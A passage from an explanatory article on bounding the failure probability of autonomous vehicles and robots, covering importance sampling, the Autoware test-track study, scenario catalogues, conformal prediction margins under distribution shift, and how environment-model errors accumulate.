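of a fall. About 125 of 1,000 runs fail, and the estimate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, which is one in a million. Its standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need some 140 million runs to be as precise.

Suppose there is a second cause of falls that the tester has not thought of, a brake that jams at the start of a run with probability 5 in a million. The true probability of a fall is then 6 in a million. The tester's simulator makes slips more common but leaves the brake at its natural rate, so 99.5% of campaigns of 1,000 runs contain no jammed brake. These campaigns give an estimate of about one in a million, a sixth of the true value, with the same small standard error as before. In the other campaigns, a single jam counts as one whole fall and raises the estimate to about one in a thousand. The estimates are therefore correct on average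 over many campaigns, even though nearly all of them are far too low.

Reweighted runs also count for different amounts, so the Clopper–Pearson interval no longer applies. The textbook interval for an average can be unreliable when a rare outcome has a large effect on that average. In an example from Budde and colleagues, the outcome had a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each sample contained 500 runs. The supposed 95% interval included the true average only 39% of the time, because most samples did not contain the outcome.

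Splitting keeps the simulator's probabilities unchanged. The tester defines stages on the way to a failure, saves the simulator's state whenever a run reaches the next stage, and restarts many copies from there. If 1 run in 100 reaches the first stage, 1 in 100 copies restarted there reaches the second, and 1 in 100 copies restarted from the second fails, the probability of failure is one in a million, and a few thousand runs at each stage are enough to estimate it. Splitting would also miss the jammed brake, which causes a fall without the run passing through the stages.

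### Autoware on a simulated test track

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied importance sampling to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test track. The track has three roundabouts and six intersections with traffic lights. The operational design domain (the conditions in which the car is meant to work) was city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and without rain or snow.

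Autoware drove about 3,500 laps among simulated human drivers, which took about 936 hours on several cloud computers. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers, based on Michigan's crash records, is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, about a thousand times lower. At the pace of these simulations, three billion laps would have taken over 90,000 years.

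Liu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Part I* (2026) that, at each step, the program multiplies the natural probability of each nearby vehicle's possible manoeuvres by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash. It then picks the most threatening vehicle, makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, and lets the others drive naturally. The weight of a lap is the product, over all steps, of each manoeuvre's natural probability divided by the probability the program used.

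The program has to estimate the chance of a crash before anyone knows how Autoware will react, so it uses a typical human driver as a stand-in. If Autoware has a weakness that human drivers lack, the program may fail to increase the frequency of the manoeuvre that exposes it. Liu and colleagues mix some natural driving into the altered behaviour to reduce this problem. Any resulting underestimate of the crash risk would make Autoware look safer than it is, so it could not explain Autoware's poor result. It would matter much more for a car that appeared to be safe.

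In a separate test, Liu and colleagues evaluated Autoware on 14 behavioural competencies, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. Each competency had between 33 and 99 test cases, each case was run three times, and a single collision meant failing the competency. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It collided in 79% of runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk and in 71% of runs with an oncoming vehicle drifting into its lane, but never with a pedestrian on a crosswalk. In two of the eight competencies it failed, it collided in under 3% of runs.

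The result of 6 passes in 14 tests is less stable than it looks, because four of the verdicts were different in an earlier version of the study. That version (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which has the same main title, reported the same crash rate and also 6 passes. In it, Autoware failed the tests for cutting in and for a vehicle drifting over from the next lane, and passed those for turning left and merging into a roundabout. The number of left-turn cases has since risen from 53 to 91, which might explain a narrow failure on that test, but both versions used 40 cases for the roundabout.

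Liu and colleagues attach a 95% confidence level to the competency tests. They base it on how much of the range of situations the passed cases cover, rather than on random sampling. To calculate this coverage, they assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar cases, and that this holds over a wider range when the case is easy. One of their own findings shows how this assumption can fail. At one roundabout, Autoware sometimes tried to replan its route around an entering vehicle and got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it. Neither finding this bug nor recognising that Autoware brakes too weakly for pedestrians required an accurate crash rate.

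### How much depends on the simulated drivers

Simulated drivers who only imitated normal driving would crash too rarely, because recorded data contain so few crashes. Liu and colleagues therefore give every driver a small probability, at each step, of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while, which can lead to running a red light or cutting someone off. The researchers then adjust how often each kind of mistake occurs, over several rounds, until the simulated mix of crashes resembles the recorded one.

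The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. This match is weaker evidence that the simulation is faithful than Liu and colleagues take it to be. They had tuned the simulation to crash statistics, and other simulated drivers could match those statistics equally well.

A crash between two human drivers often requires both a mistake by one and a failure by the other to avoid it. Suppose there are 3 crashes per million miles. Drivers could be making 1,000 mistakes over that distance, of which other drivers fail to avoid 0.3%, or 2,000 mistakes, of which others fail to avoid 0.15%. Crash records would be the same in both cases. But a car that fails to avoid half of other drivers' mistakes would crash 500 times per million miles in the first case and 1,000 times in the second. Autoware is also poor at avoiding such mistakes, at least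 at roundabouts, where it did not give up its right of way until an aggressive driver was already in its path. Records of near misses would help show which case is closer to reality.

An error of this kind could change Autoware's rate by a factor of two or perhaps ten, and it would still be far worse than human drivers. If a car's simulated rate were close to the human one, the same error could change whether the car appears better or worse than human drivers.

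The rate also leaves out crashes caused by perception errors. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so it could not misread a camera image or overlook a pedestrian. The complete system would probably crash more often.

The trials on the real track were demonstrations. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving (version 12.5.5) faced a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms and passed all ten cases. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, they would only have bounded the failure probability at about 26%. The researchers also drove a Lincoln running Autoware around the track among virtual vehicles, again bypassing perception, and saw crashes like those in the simulation. This was a useful check on the physics of the car, but it could not reveal errors in the simulated drivers, because the track test used the same ones.

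### Passing a catalogue of scenarios

Many developers prefer to test cars on a catalogue of difficult situations, because random driving is mostly uneventful. Zhao and colleagues explain why the results do not add up to a failure rate. If a car fails in scenario i with probability θᵢ, and that scenario makes up a share Opᵢ of all the situations it meets on the road, its overall failure probability is

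θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ

A catalogue gives evidence about the θᵢ but usually none about the shares. For example, at the 79% collision rate with pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, such encounters add about 0.8 percentage points to a car's failure probability if they make up 1 in 100 of the situations it meets, but only about 0.008 points if they make up 1 in 10,000. The 79% is also not a rate for ordinary traffic, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included more high-risk cases.

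Even a perfect score on fifty random cases in a scenario only bounds the failure probability there at about 6%, and it gives no bound for scenarios missing from the catalogue. The 14 competencies correspond to crash types that account for 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, so more than a third of reported crashes there are of other types.

Catalogues are better suited to finding bugs, but Zhao and colleagues show that they are not always better than random driving even for that. Suppose a car has one bug, which can appear in only one of n scenarios, and the tester divides the runs equally among them. The catalogue is then more likely to expose the bug if that scenario makes up less than 1/n of normal driving, or about 7% with 14 scenarios. If the scenario is more common than that, random driving will test it more often than the catalogue, and any bug it finds is likely to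 matter on the road.

### More runs of the same simulator

Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into three parts. Two are sampling errors, one for each estimate, and they shrink as the samples grow. The third is the difference between the true failure probabilities in the simulator and on the road, which stays the same until someone improves the simulator.

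They illustrate this with made-up figures for near misses. A car has 17 near misses in 500 random situations on the road, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated situations, or 2.25%. The tester wants to be 95% confident that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data don't support that confidence, even after the tester doubles the number of simulated runs. After changes to the simulator, the simulated rate rises to 2.9% and the data meet the requirement. The tester then runs 50,000 more simulations and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

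That interval is only 0.3 percentage points wide, but it applies only to the simulator. The road data alone are consistent with anything from about 1.8% to 5%, and the tester has accepted a possible gap of two points between simulator and road. The check is even weaker for rare failures. A small road sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that is wrong by a factor of a hundred may still match it perfectly.

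## Bounds calibrated on recorded data

A developer who doubts the simulator can use recordings of the real environment instead. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and the developer has 99 recordings showing how far off such predictions were. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a margin of error for the next prediction. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody understands.

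### The 90th of 99 errors

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the version known as split conformal prediction, which needs little computing. The developer divides the data into two parts and trains the predictor on one of them. The other part is the calibration set. For each case in it, the developer computes a score that measures how wrong the prediction was, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest. To allow a miss with probability α, the developer uses as the margin the score in position

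⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, this is 100 × 0.9, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.6 metres, the robot treats everywhere within 0.6 metres of the predicted position as a place where the pedestrian might be.

The proof that this margin covers the next pedestrian with 90% probability uses only the ranks of the errors. With the new error added to the 99 old ones, there are 100. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. Ignoring ties, it is within the margin exactly when it is one of the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. A poor predictor makes larger errors and so has a wider margin, but the coverage is still 90%.

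The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the data would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. Errors recorded in summer may not be exchangeable with a new error in winter if people walk differently on ice.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases, but a robot in service uses only one calibration set. If the scores vary continuously, the coverage from a random calibration set of 99 recordings follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets give a margin that covers less than 85% of new cases. With 999 recordings, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. A developer with only 99 can instead set the margin at the 95th smallest error, which covers at least 90% of new cases with about 97% confidence.

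The number of recordings, n, also limits how small α can be. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only valid margin is infinite. So 99 recordings can support a miss probability of 1 in 100 at best, and a miss probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recordings.

To bound the miss probability at 1 in 1,000, 999 recordings are enough, but the guarantee is weaker than the one the lane-keeping robot gets from 2,995 clean trips. With 999 recordings, the margin is the largest recorded error, and for 37% of calibration sets the true miss probability is above 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000, the developer also needs 2,995 recordings.

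### From a margin to a path

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 method that uses the margin to plan a robot's path. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.8 metres from a pedestrian and the margin is 0.6 metres. The planner looks for a path that stays at least 1.4 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position. Whenever the pedestrian stays within the margin, the real distance is at least 0.8 metres, so the robot keeps its distance with at least 90% probability.

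A path has many time steps, and the margin has to hold at all of them. With 50 steps and a separate margin for each, the developer could allow a miss probability of 0.2% per step, but that would take at least 499 recorded walks. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a version that gives each recorded walk a single score, its largest error at any step. If the margin is the 90th smallest of 99 such scores, the probability of a miss anywhere on the next walk is at most 10%.

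Errors usually grow with time, so the largest error tends to come from the last few steps, and a margin based on it is needlessly wide at the start. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each error by a constant for its time step before taking the largest. With well-chosen constants, the margin starts narrow and widens along the path.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the basic method on a simulated robot that had to pass close to two places at set times. The robot knew their locations only from noisy sensors, so the researchers calibrated a margin meant to cover the sensor error 95% of the time. In 500 repetitions for each size of calibration set, the margin covered the error in 96.3% of cases with 100 samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Chance alone would move these figures by about a percentage point. All the samples came from the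 same random-number generator, so they were exchangeable by design, which real sensor readings might not be.

### A warning system for drivers

The same method can set the threshold for an alarm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built a system that predicts how close other cars will come and warns the driver if the predicted distance is too small. They set the threshold using only recorded situations that became unsafe. The guarantee therefore limits missed alarms to a chosen share of the situations that become unsafe.

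A target of 5% missed alarms requires at least 20 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 are enough to avoid most false alarms. They tested the system on two public collections of driving recordings, each supplying 50 to 70 unsafe examples or slightly fewer. The share of missed alarms was always within the theoretical limit and within 1 or 2 percentage points of the target. On the collection from Boston and Singapore, the system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations.

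Luo and colleagues also tried the method on a robot gripper, where the alarm had to predict failed grasps of computer-generated objects. With a 5% limit on missed failures, the alarm missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms for 11% of the good grasps. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and gave false alarms for 4%. They then replaced the gripper's predictions with random numbers. The share of missed failures still stayed within the limit, because the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the predictor, but the alarm became much less useful because it went off for 90% to 95% of good grasps.

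Luo and colleagues ran 100 trials, each time shuffling the data and dividing them again into calibration and test cases. Shuffling makes the cases exchangeable, so the trials confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence that a threshold calibrated in Boston would work in Chicago.

The guarantee applies to each alarm separately, so failures may still cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. If fog makes the predictor less accurate, many cars could fail to raise an alarm on the same morning. The share of missed alarms varied little between trials, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence against such clusters. But they used only one trajectory from each scene and shuffled the scenes, which would have spread a cluster from one foggy morning across both halves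 of the data.

### Cases that the average hides

Suppose 5% of the pedestrians a robot meets are running children, and the predictor is badly wrong about all of them because it predicts steady walking. A margin that covers 94.7% of the other pedestrians and none of the children still has 90% coverage overall. The robot's bound would be correct but would not protect the children, who are the most likely to run in front of it.

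Ideally, the margin would cover 90% of outcomes in every kind of situation. Lindemann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions, such as a limited number of possible situations. Some methods widen the margin when the predictor is less certain, which often helps, but they still guarantee that coverage only on average across situations.

A developer who knows which group is at risk can keep a separate list of errors for it, as Luo and colleagues did for unsafe situations. To cover 90% of running children, for example, the developer needs recordings of at least 9 of them, which means recording about 180 pedestrians if 5% are running children. Covering 99% takes at least 99 running children, or about 2,000 pedestrians in all. A separate list does not help with groups the developer has not thought of or cannot recognise while the robot is moving.

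### Missed predictions and crashes

The robot does not necessarily hit a pedestrian who leaves the margin, because the pedestrian may have stepped away or the robot may have had time to react. In the simulations of Rahaman and colleagues, collisions happened only when other road users were well outside their predicted regions. The robot had fewer collisions when it replanned at every time step instead of following its first plan to the end, even in environments where coverage had dropped. A 10% limit on missed predictions may therefore be far above the actual crash rate.

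Crashes can also happen while every prediction is within its margin. The guarantee assumes that the planner always finds a path that avoids all the margins, but in a crowded corridor there may be none. The robot then has to do something the guarantee doesn't cover, and even stopping is unsafe if someone is running up behind it. The method also assumes that the robot moves as its controller expects and detects everyone nearby, since a pedestrian the camera misses has no predicted path and so no margin.

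A test that counts collisions gives little evidence about coverage. Bounding the crash rate requires either evidence about crashes or an argument that connects crashes to missed predictions.

### When the recordings no longer match the street

Changes in weather and season can break exchangeability, and so can the robot's own behavior. People walk differently in front of a slow car than in front of one that is speeding up. If a developer records pedestrians around a cautious robot and then uses a narrow margin to make it bolder, the recordings no longer represent how people will move around it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the margin affects the robot's path, the path affects how people move, and their movements determine how large the margin needs to be.

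One remedy is to reweight the old data. Suppose 20% of the recordings are from rainy days, but the robot will now work in a city where it rains half the time. Each rainy recording should then count 2.5 times and each dry one 0.625 times. The developer finds the margin that covers 90% of the weighted cases, with a small correction for the new case. This margin is valid provided that only the frequency of rain has changed and pedestrians in the rain behave as they did before.

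*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reviews extensions of this idea to settings where an agent's own behaviour changes the data. These methods require calculating how much more or less probable each recorded case has become. The paper notes that the difficulty of this calculation has held back practical use, especially when a case consists of many numbers, as a camera image does.

Another remedy is to adjust the margin while the robot is working. After each prediction, the robot checks whether the outcome was within the margin and applies the rule

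new margin = old margin + η × (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 or 0 and η is a step size. With η = 0.1 metres and α = 0.1, each miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and each success narrows it by 1 centimetre. The margin is stable when there are nine successes for every miss.

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, give a short proof that the average miss rate approaches α however the environment changes. After T predictions, the margin has moved by η times the difference between the actual number of misses and αT. If no error can be larger than B, the margin can't grow much beyond B, because a margin that wide produces no misses and starts to shrink. The average miss rate is therefore at most

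α + (B + η) / (ηT)

With errors of up to 2 metres, the second term is 21/T, so the limit on the average is 12.1% after 1,000 predictions and 62.5% after 40.

The guarantee does not apply to any particular moment. Starting from a margin of zero, the robot in this example could miss more than 20 times in a row before the margin was wide enough, and a child might be nearby during those misses. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) extend the method to robots that learn the true outcome only some of the time, by adjusting the margin in larger steps when feedback is less likely. They acknowledge that the guarantee concerns the long run, while real robots usually work for a limited time.

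Huang and colleagues also have to assume that the robot can fall back on safer behaviour, such as slowing down, that makes its predictions more accurate. They tested the idea in a simulated highway with 50 other cars. A controller switched from a fast driving policy to a cautious one when the predicted distance to other cars, adjusted by a margin set for 90% coverage, became too small. The researchers trained both policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then raised the maximum to 50. Drives ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The fast policy alone lasted 13.3 seconds on average and the switching controller 34.9, though the switching controller also drove more slowly, at 25 metres per second instead of 36. Given the 40-second limit, an average of 34.9 seconds means that at least 12% of the switching controller's drives ended in a collision.

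### Allowing for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction widens the margin in advance so that it remains valid for any shift up to a stated size. Rahaman and colleagues describe a version that expresses the size as two numbers, ε and ρ. Every error may grow by up to ε, and a share ρ of cases may change in any way. Suppose a developer has 999 recordings, wants 90% coverage, and allows for ε = 0.2 metres and ρ = 5%. The margin is the 951st smallest error plus 0.2 metres, where ordinary conformal prediction would use the 900th. If ρ is as large as the allowed miss rate α, which is 10% in this example, no finite margin is enough. No finite margin can therefore support a claim of one in a million if the shift may change even one case in a million arbitrarily.

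Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply the same principle to people who react to the robot. They begin with a margin wide enough to be safe, run the robot many times, and calculate the margin q that would have covered the errors in those runs. Before they adopt a bolder plan, they add an allowance for how much people might change their behaviour in response. They assume that each unit of change in the margin can change other people's paths by at most κ units. If κ is below 1 and q is smaller than the current margin r, the next margin is

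(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

A simulation with six drones used κ = 0.6 and started with a margin of 8 metres. The first 200 runs required only 1.31 metres, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.82 metres. After five updates it was 1.02 metres. The drone that used the method could then fly more directly to its goal, and coverage stayed above the 90% target.

The other simulation had a car and a pedestrian who shied away from it. The researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. With 1,000 runs in each round, their margin settled at about 0.78 in the simulation's units of distance, and coverage stayed at the 90% target. A margin calibrated on a pedestrian who did not react to the car was only about 0.54, and it covered almost none of the pedestrian's actual paths. Recalibrating after every round without the allowance also gave near-zero coverage in the early rounds,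 and coverage recovered only once the margin had stopped changing.

The drone simulation is weaker evidence that the allowance prevents crashes, because none of the four methods compared, including ordinary conformal prediction, had a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions in a group where every drone did so. Each round had 100 test runs, so a round without collisions only bounds the collision probability at about 3% per run.

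Their guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each round separately, so one false margin over 20 rounds would be unsurprising. Their proof that the margin eventually settles requires κ to be below 1/3, so it does not cover the drone simulation, although the margin settled there anyway.

Two other papers address the same problem with somewhat different guarantees. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which this converges. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies an allowance for changes in behaviour, like that of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, to teams of robots.

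### Who supplies the size of the shift

Every robust margin depends on how strongly people might react to the robot, and the calibration data do not contain that number. In the car simulation, the researchers could work it out because they had written the equation for the pedestrian's reactions. Nobody has such an equation for real pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a general worst-case formula, but its result grows exponentially with the number of time steps and soon becomes too conservative to use. They suggest estimating the number by trying a range of margins and measuring how much people's paths change. The estimate can be wrong, which lowers the confidence level, and the robot has to drive among people while the developer collects the data.

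Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. They propose estimating it from a few recordings made in the new environment. For conditions with no recordings, they use data from the most similar known conditions.

They tested this on a simulated two-lane corridor, where a car had to avoid two moving obstacles. Ten test environments differed from the original in how fast the obstacles moved and how far they drifted sideways. The researchers used five of the ten to train a diffusion model, the kind of program used to generate images, to produce artificial prediction errors for a given amount of sideways movement. The car measured that movement for a short time, then calibrated its margin on artificial errors generated for the amount it measured.

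With a margin from the original environment, the car often collided when it could not replan. Using artificial errors without a robust allowance also led to some collisions. With the allowance, coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments and there were almost no collisions, whether Rahaman and colleagues estimated the shift from test data or calculated it from the generator's own errors.

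Four of the five environments missing from the training data fell between two that the generator had seen, so data from similar conditions was a good guide. The result is less informative about a new kind of change, such as obstacles that suddenly stop. The car could also measure the one quantity that distinguished the environments. On a real street, the relevant difference might be a school holiday or a broken traffic light, and the developer would have to know in advance that it mattered.

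A small sample from the new street cannot rule out rare changes either. If a developer records 50 walks there and sees nothing unusual, then at 95% confidence, up to 5.8% of walks could still be of a kind that never appeared in the sample. If those walks could differ in any way, ρ has to be at least 5.8%, which allows a claim of 90% coverage but not 99%. The developer could do about as well without the old recordings by using the largest error in the 50 new walks as the margin, which would cover at least 94.2% of walks at the same confidence. The old recordings can support a stronger claim only if the developer assumes something about how the two streets differ.

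## What a wrong environment model does to a bound

Small errors in an environment model's probabilities can make a failure-rate bound badly wrong, because they can add up over the agent's many steps. If we know how accurate the individual probabilities are, we can use a short argument to derive a limit on how far off the bound can be.

### Small errors over many steps

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of outcomes. If a robot either moves forward or stays still, and the probability that it moves forward is 0.6 in the environment model and 0.4 in reality, the distance is 0.2.

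Suppose that in every state, the environment model's transition probabilities are within ε of the real ones. Imagine two robots that start in the same state, one moving according to the environment model and the other according to the real probabilities. The two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can link the robots' random draws to make them move identically with at least that probability. After T steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. As long as they are together, either both have failed or neither has. The calculated and true failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most

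1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

If an engineer calculates a failure probability of one in a million over 1,000 steps, the possible error Tε is no larger than that probability only when ε is at most one in a billion. By the rule of three, ruling out an unexpected transition more likely than that takes about three billion observations of each state.

The limit is a worst case. The true error comes close to it when the environment model omits a small direct risk at every step. For example, a battery fire with a probability of one in a billion per step would add one in a million over 1,000 steps, doubling the failure probability. The error is often smaller. In the first example, the floor was more slippery than the engineer believed. With ε = 0.2 and three steps, the inequality allowed an error of up to 0.488, but the actual error was 0.152.

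An exact formula explains the difference. The error in the failure probability is

Σ v(s) × Σ [P_real(s, s′) − P_model(s, s′)] × x(s′)

where v(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in the real environment, and x(s′) is the calculated failure probability from the next state. Suppose the corridor robot recovers from a drift with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8 and leaves its lane correspondingly more often. It drifts about 0.109 times per trip, and each drift is 0.01 more likely to end outside the lane, where x is 1, instead of back in the centre, where x is 0.022. The failure probability therefore rises by 0.109 × 0.01 × 0.978, or about 0.001. An engineer with a limited budget should measure most carefully in states that the robot visits often and from which the next move makes a large difference to safety.

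Proportional errors accumulate too. If every transition probability is right to within 0.1% of its value, the true failure probability over 1,000 steps is at most 1.001^1000 (about 2.7) times the calculated one. With errors of 1%, the factor could be as high as 21,000. If the environment model omits a transition, its modeled probability is zero, and no such factor limits the resulting error.

### Errors that persist

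The two-robot argument also requires the state to include everything that affects the next step. For a robot with a camera, the state may have to include the cause of the robot's last perception error.

For the taxiing aircraft that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed, a breach of the heading limit would become nearly five times as likely if estimates carried over in one case out of ten. A smear on the lens that affected only one kind of mistake could raise the probability almost as much. The first wrong turn has a probability of 0.266, and the probability that the network then wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line is 0.339. If the smear raised the chance of misreading a right heading as a left one at the second decision from 0.107 to 0.5, the two-decision probability of a breach would rise from about 0.010 to 0.266 × 0.339 × 0.5, or about 0.045.

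The 0.5 is invented, but a reader could not rule it out from the network's error table. The 10.7% is an average over all the pictures taken with the aircraft heading right. The error rate after a mistaken "left" could still be 50% if no more than about a fifth of those pictures followed such a mistake.

One remedy is to make the network's last estimate part of the state. The engineer then needs pictures in the order the camera took them, and more of them, because each true heading has three sets of error frequencies instead of one. If a smear lasts for a hundred pictures, the state may need to include earlier estimates too.

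Persistent errors also weaken the protection a robot gets from looking more than once. If each look misses an obstacle with probability 0.1, three independent looks all miss it with probability 0.001. If each miss raises the probability of missing on the next look to 0.5, the probability of three misses is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 25 times higher. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), which presents a safety system for robots in unfamiliar places, treats this dependence as normal, noting that a region that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next.

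### The chance that the environment model is wrong

The inequality is useful only if someone can estimate ε. Often nobody can, and the engineer has to consider that the environment model may be wrong in some unknown way. The formula of Ord and colleagues applies here, with the environment model in place of the argument. It adds the probability of failure if the model is right to the probability of failure if it is wrong, weighting each by the probability of that case.

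Suppose the calculated bound is one in a million per trip, there is a 1% chance that the environment model is wrong, and a robot with a wrong one fails on 1% of its trips. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated bound. Halving the chance of a wrong environment model would nearly halve the total. The calculated part can become almost irrelevant. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a disaster. The chance of a flaw in any argument for such a number must be far greater than the number.

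The 1 in 10,000 failure probability is an average of two very different cases. If the environment model is right, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips will probably have no failures. If the model is wrong, the fleet will have about 100 failures on average, because the same mistake affects every trip. A fairly short trial can distinguish these cases. After 300 trips without a failure, the chance that the environment model is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the total failure probability falls to about 6 in a million. But the trial works only because this mistake causes failures so often. If a wrong environment model made the robot fail an average of once in 10,000 trips, the robot would still have a 97% chance of completing 300 trips without a failure.

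To see where the 1% might come from, Ord and colleagues look at retractions and at how often careful people make mistakes elsewhere. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps in an argument. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

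These figures mostly concern errors in calculation and writing. Ord and colleagues consider separately whether the model is adequate. Their main example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. The accelerator analysis also left something out. It inferred safety partly from the Earth's survival, but nobody would have been alive to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. The accelerator had been running for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this. These cases show that experts can miss something important when the stakes are high, but they don't show how often this happens, because Ord and colleagues chose cases where something had gone wrong.

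For a robot with a camera, the 1% may be too low. If the engineer collected all the data in dry weather and it rains on one trip in ten, the environment model could be wrong on 10% of trips even if the calculation is correct.

Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, even if nothing can remove it because any new argument could also be flawed. If two environment models each independently have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But two teams that use the same recordings or the same simulator will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second model is wrong half the time when the first is, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 200.

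Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. If someone thinks there is a 90% chance that their approach is mistaken and the calculated bound should stand, that person would still put the robot's failure probability at 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about 11 in a million, which is eleven times the bound.

### Separate error tables for day and night

Some causes of error, such as darkness, are predictable. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the taxiing pictures into bright and dark ones and built a separate table of errors for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network classified 964 bright pictures correctly and 44 as on the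 line but heading left. For dark pictures, the counts were 499 and 621.

Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or break its heading limit during two 20-step stretches. The three starting conditions in the table hold with at least 90% probability, and they assumed the worst about the remaining cases.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre line, any heading | Starts far to the right |
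|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| One pooled table | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

If the separate tables are right, the pooled figure of 0.307 for an aircraft that starts centred and straight is ten times too high in bright light and little more than half the true figure in the dark. Using the pooled table is equivalent to choosing the lighting independently for each picture, although real lighting persists from one picture to the next. Separate tables therefore also correct for errors that persist because of the lighting. But errors within each table are still independent from picture to picture, so a dirty lens would cause the same problem as before.

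An operator may not know when the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers any order of conditions. Suppose the aircraft's starting position is good enough to keep the failure probability of one stretch at or below ε, whatever the lighting, and suppose that an aircraft that gets through the stretch always ends in a position that is good enough in the same sense. Then the failure probability over k stretches is at most

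1 − (1 − ε)^k

With bright stretches only, the rule works for ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of about 10% after ten stretches and 50% after 69. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, Watson and colleagues used ε = 0.306, which gives a limit of 52% after two stretches and 84% after five. Limits that high are useful mainly as a reason to keep the aircraft off the taxiway at night.

They also applied the method to a simulated race car that estimates its position by laser. The failure probability was 0.069 for a track of four right turns and 0.338 for four left turns. A designer could restrict this car to clockwise tracks while improving how it handles left turns.

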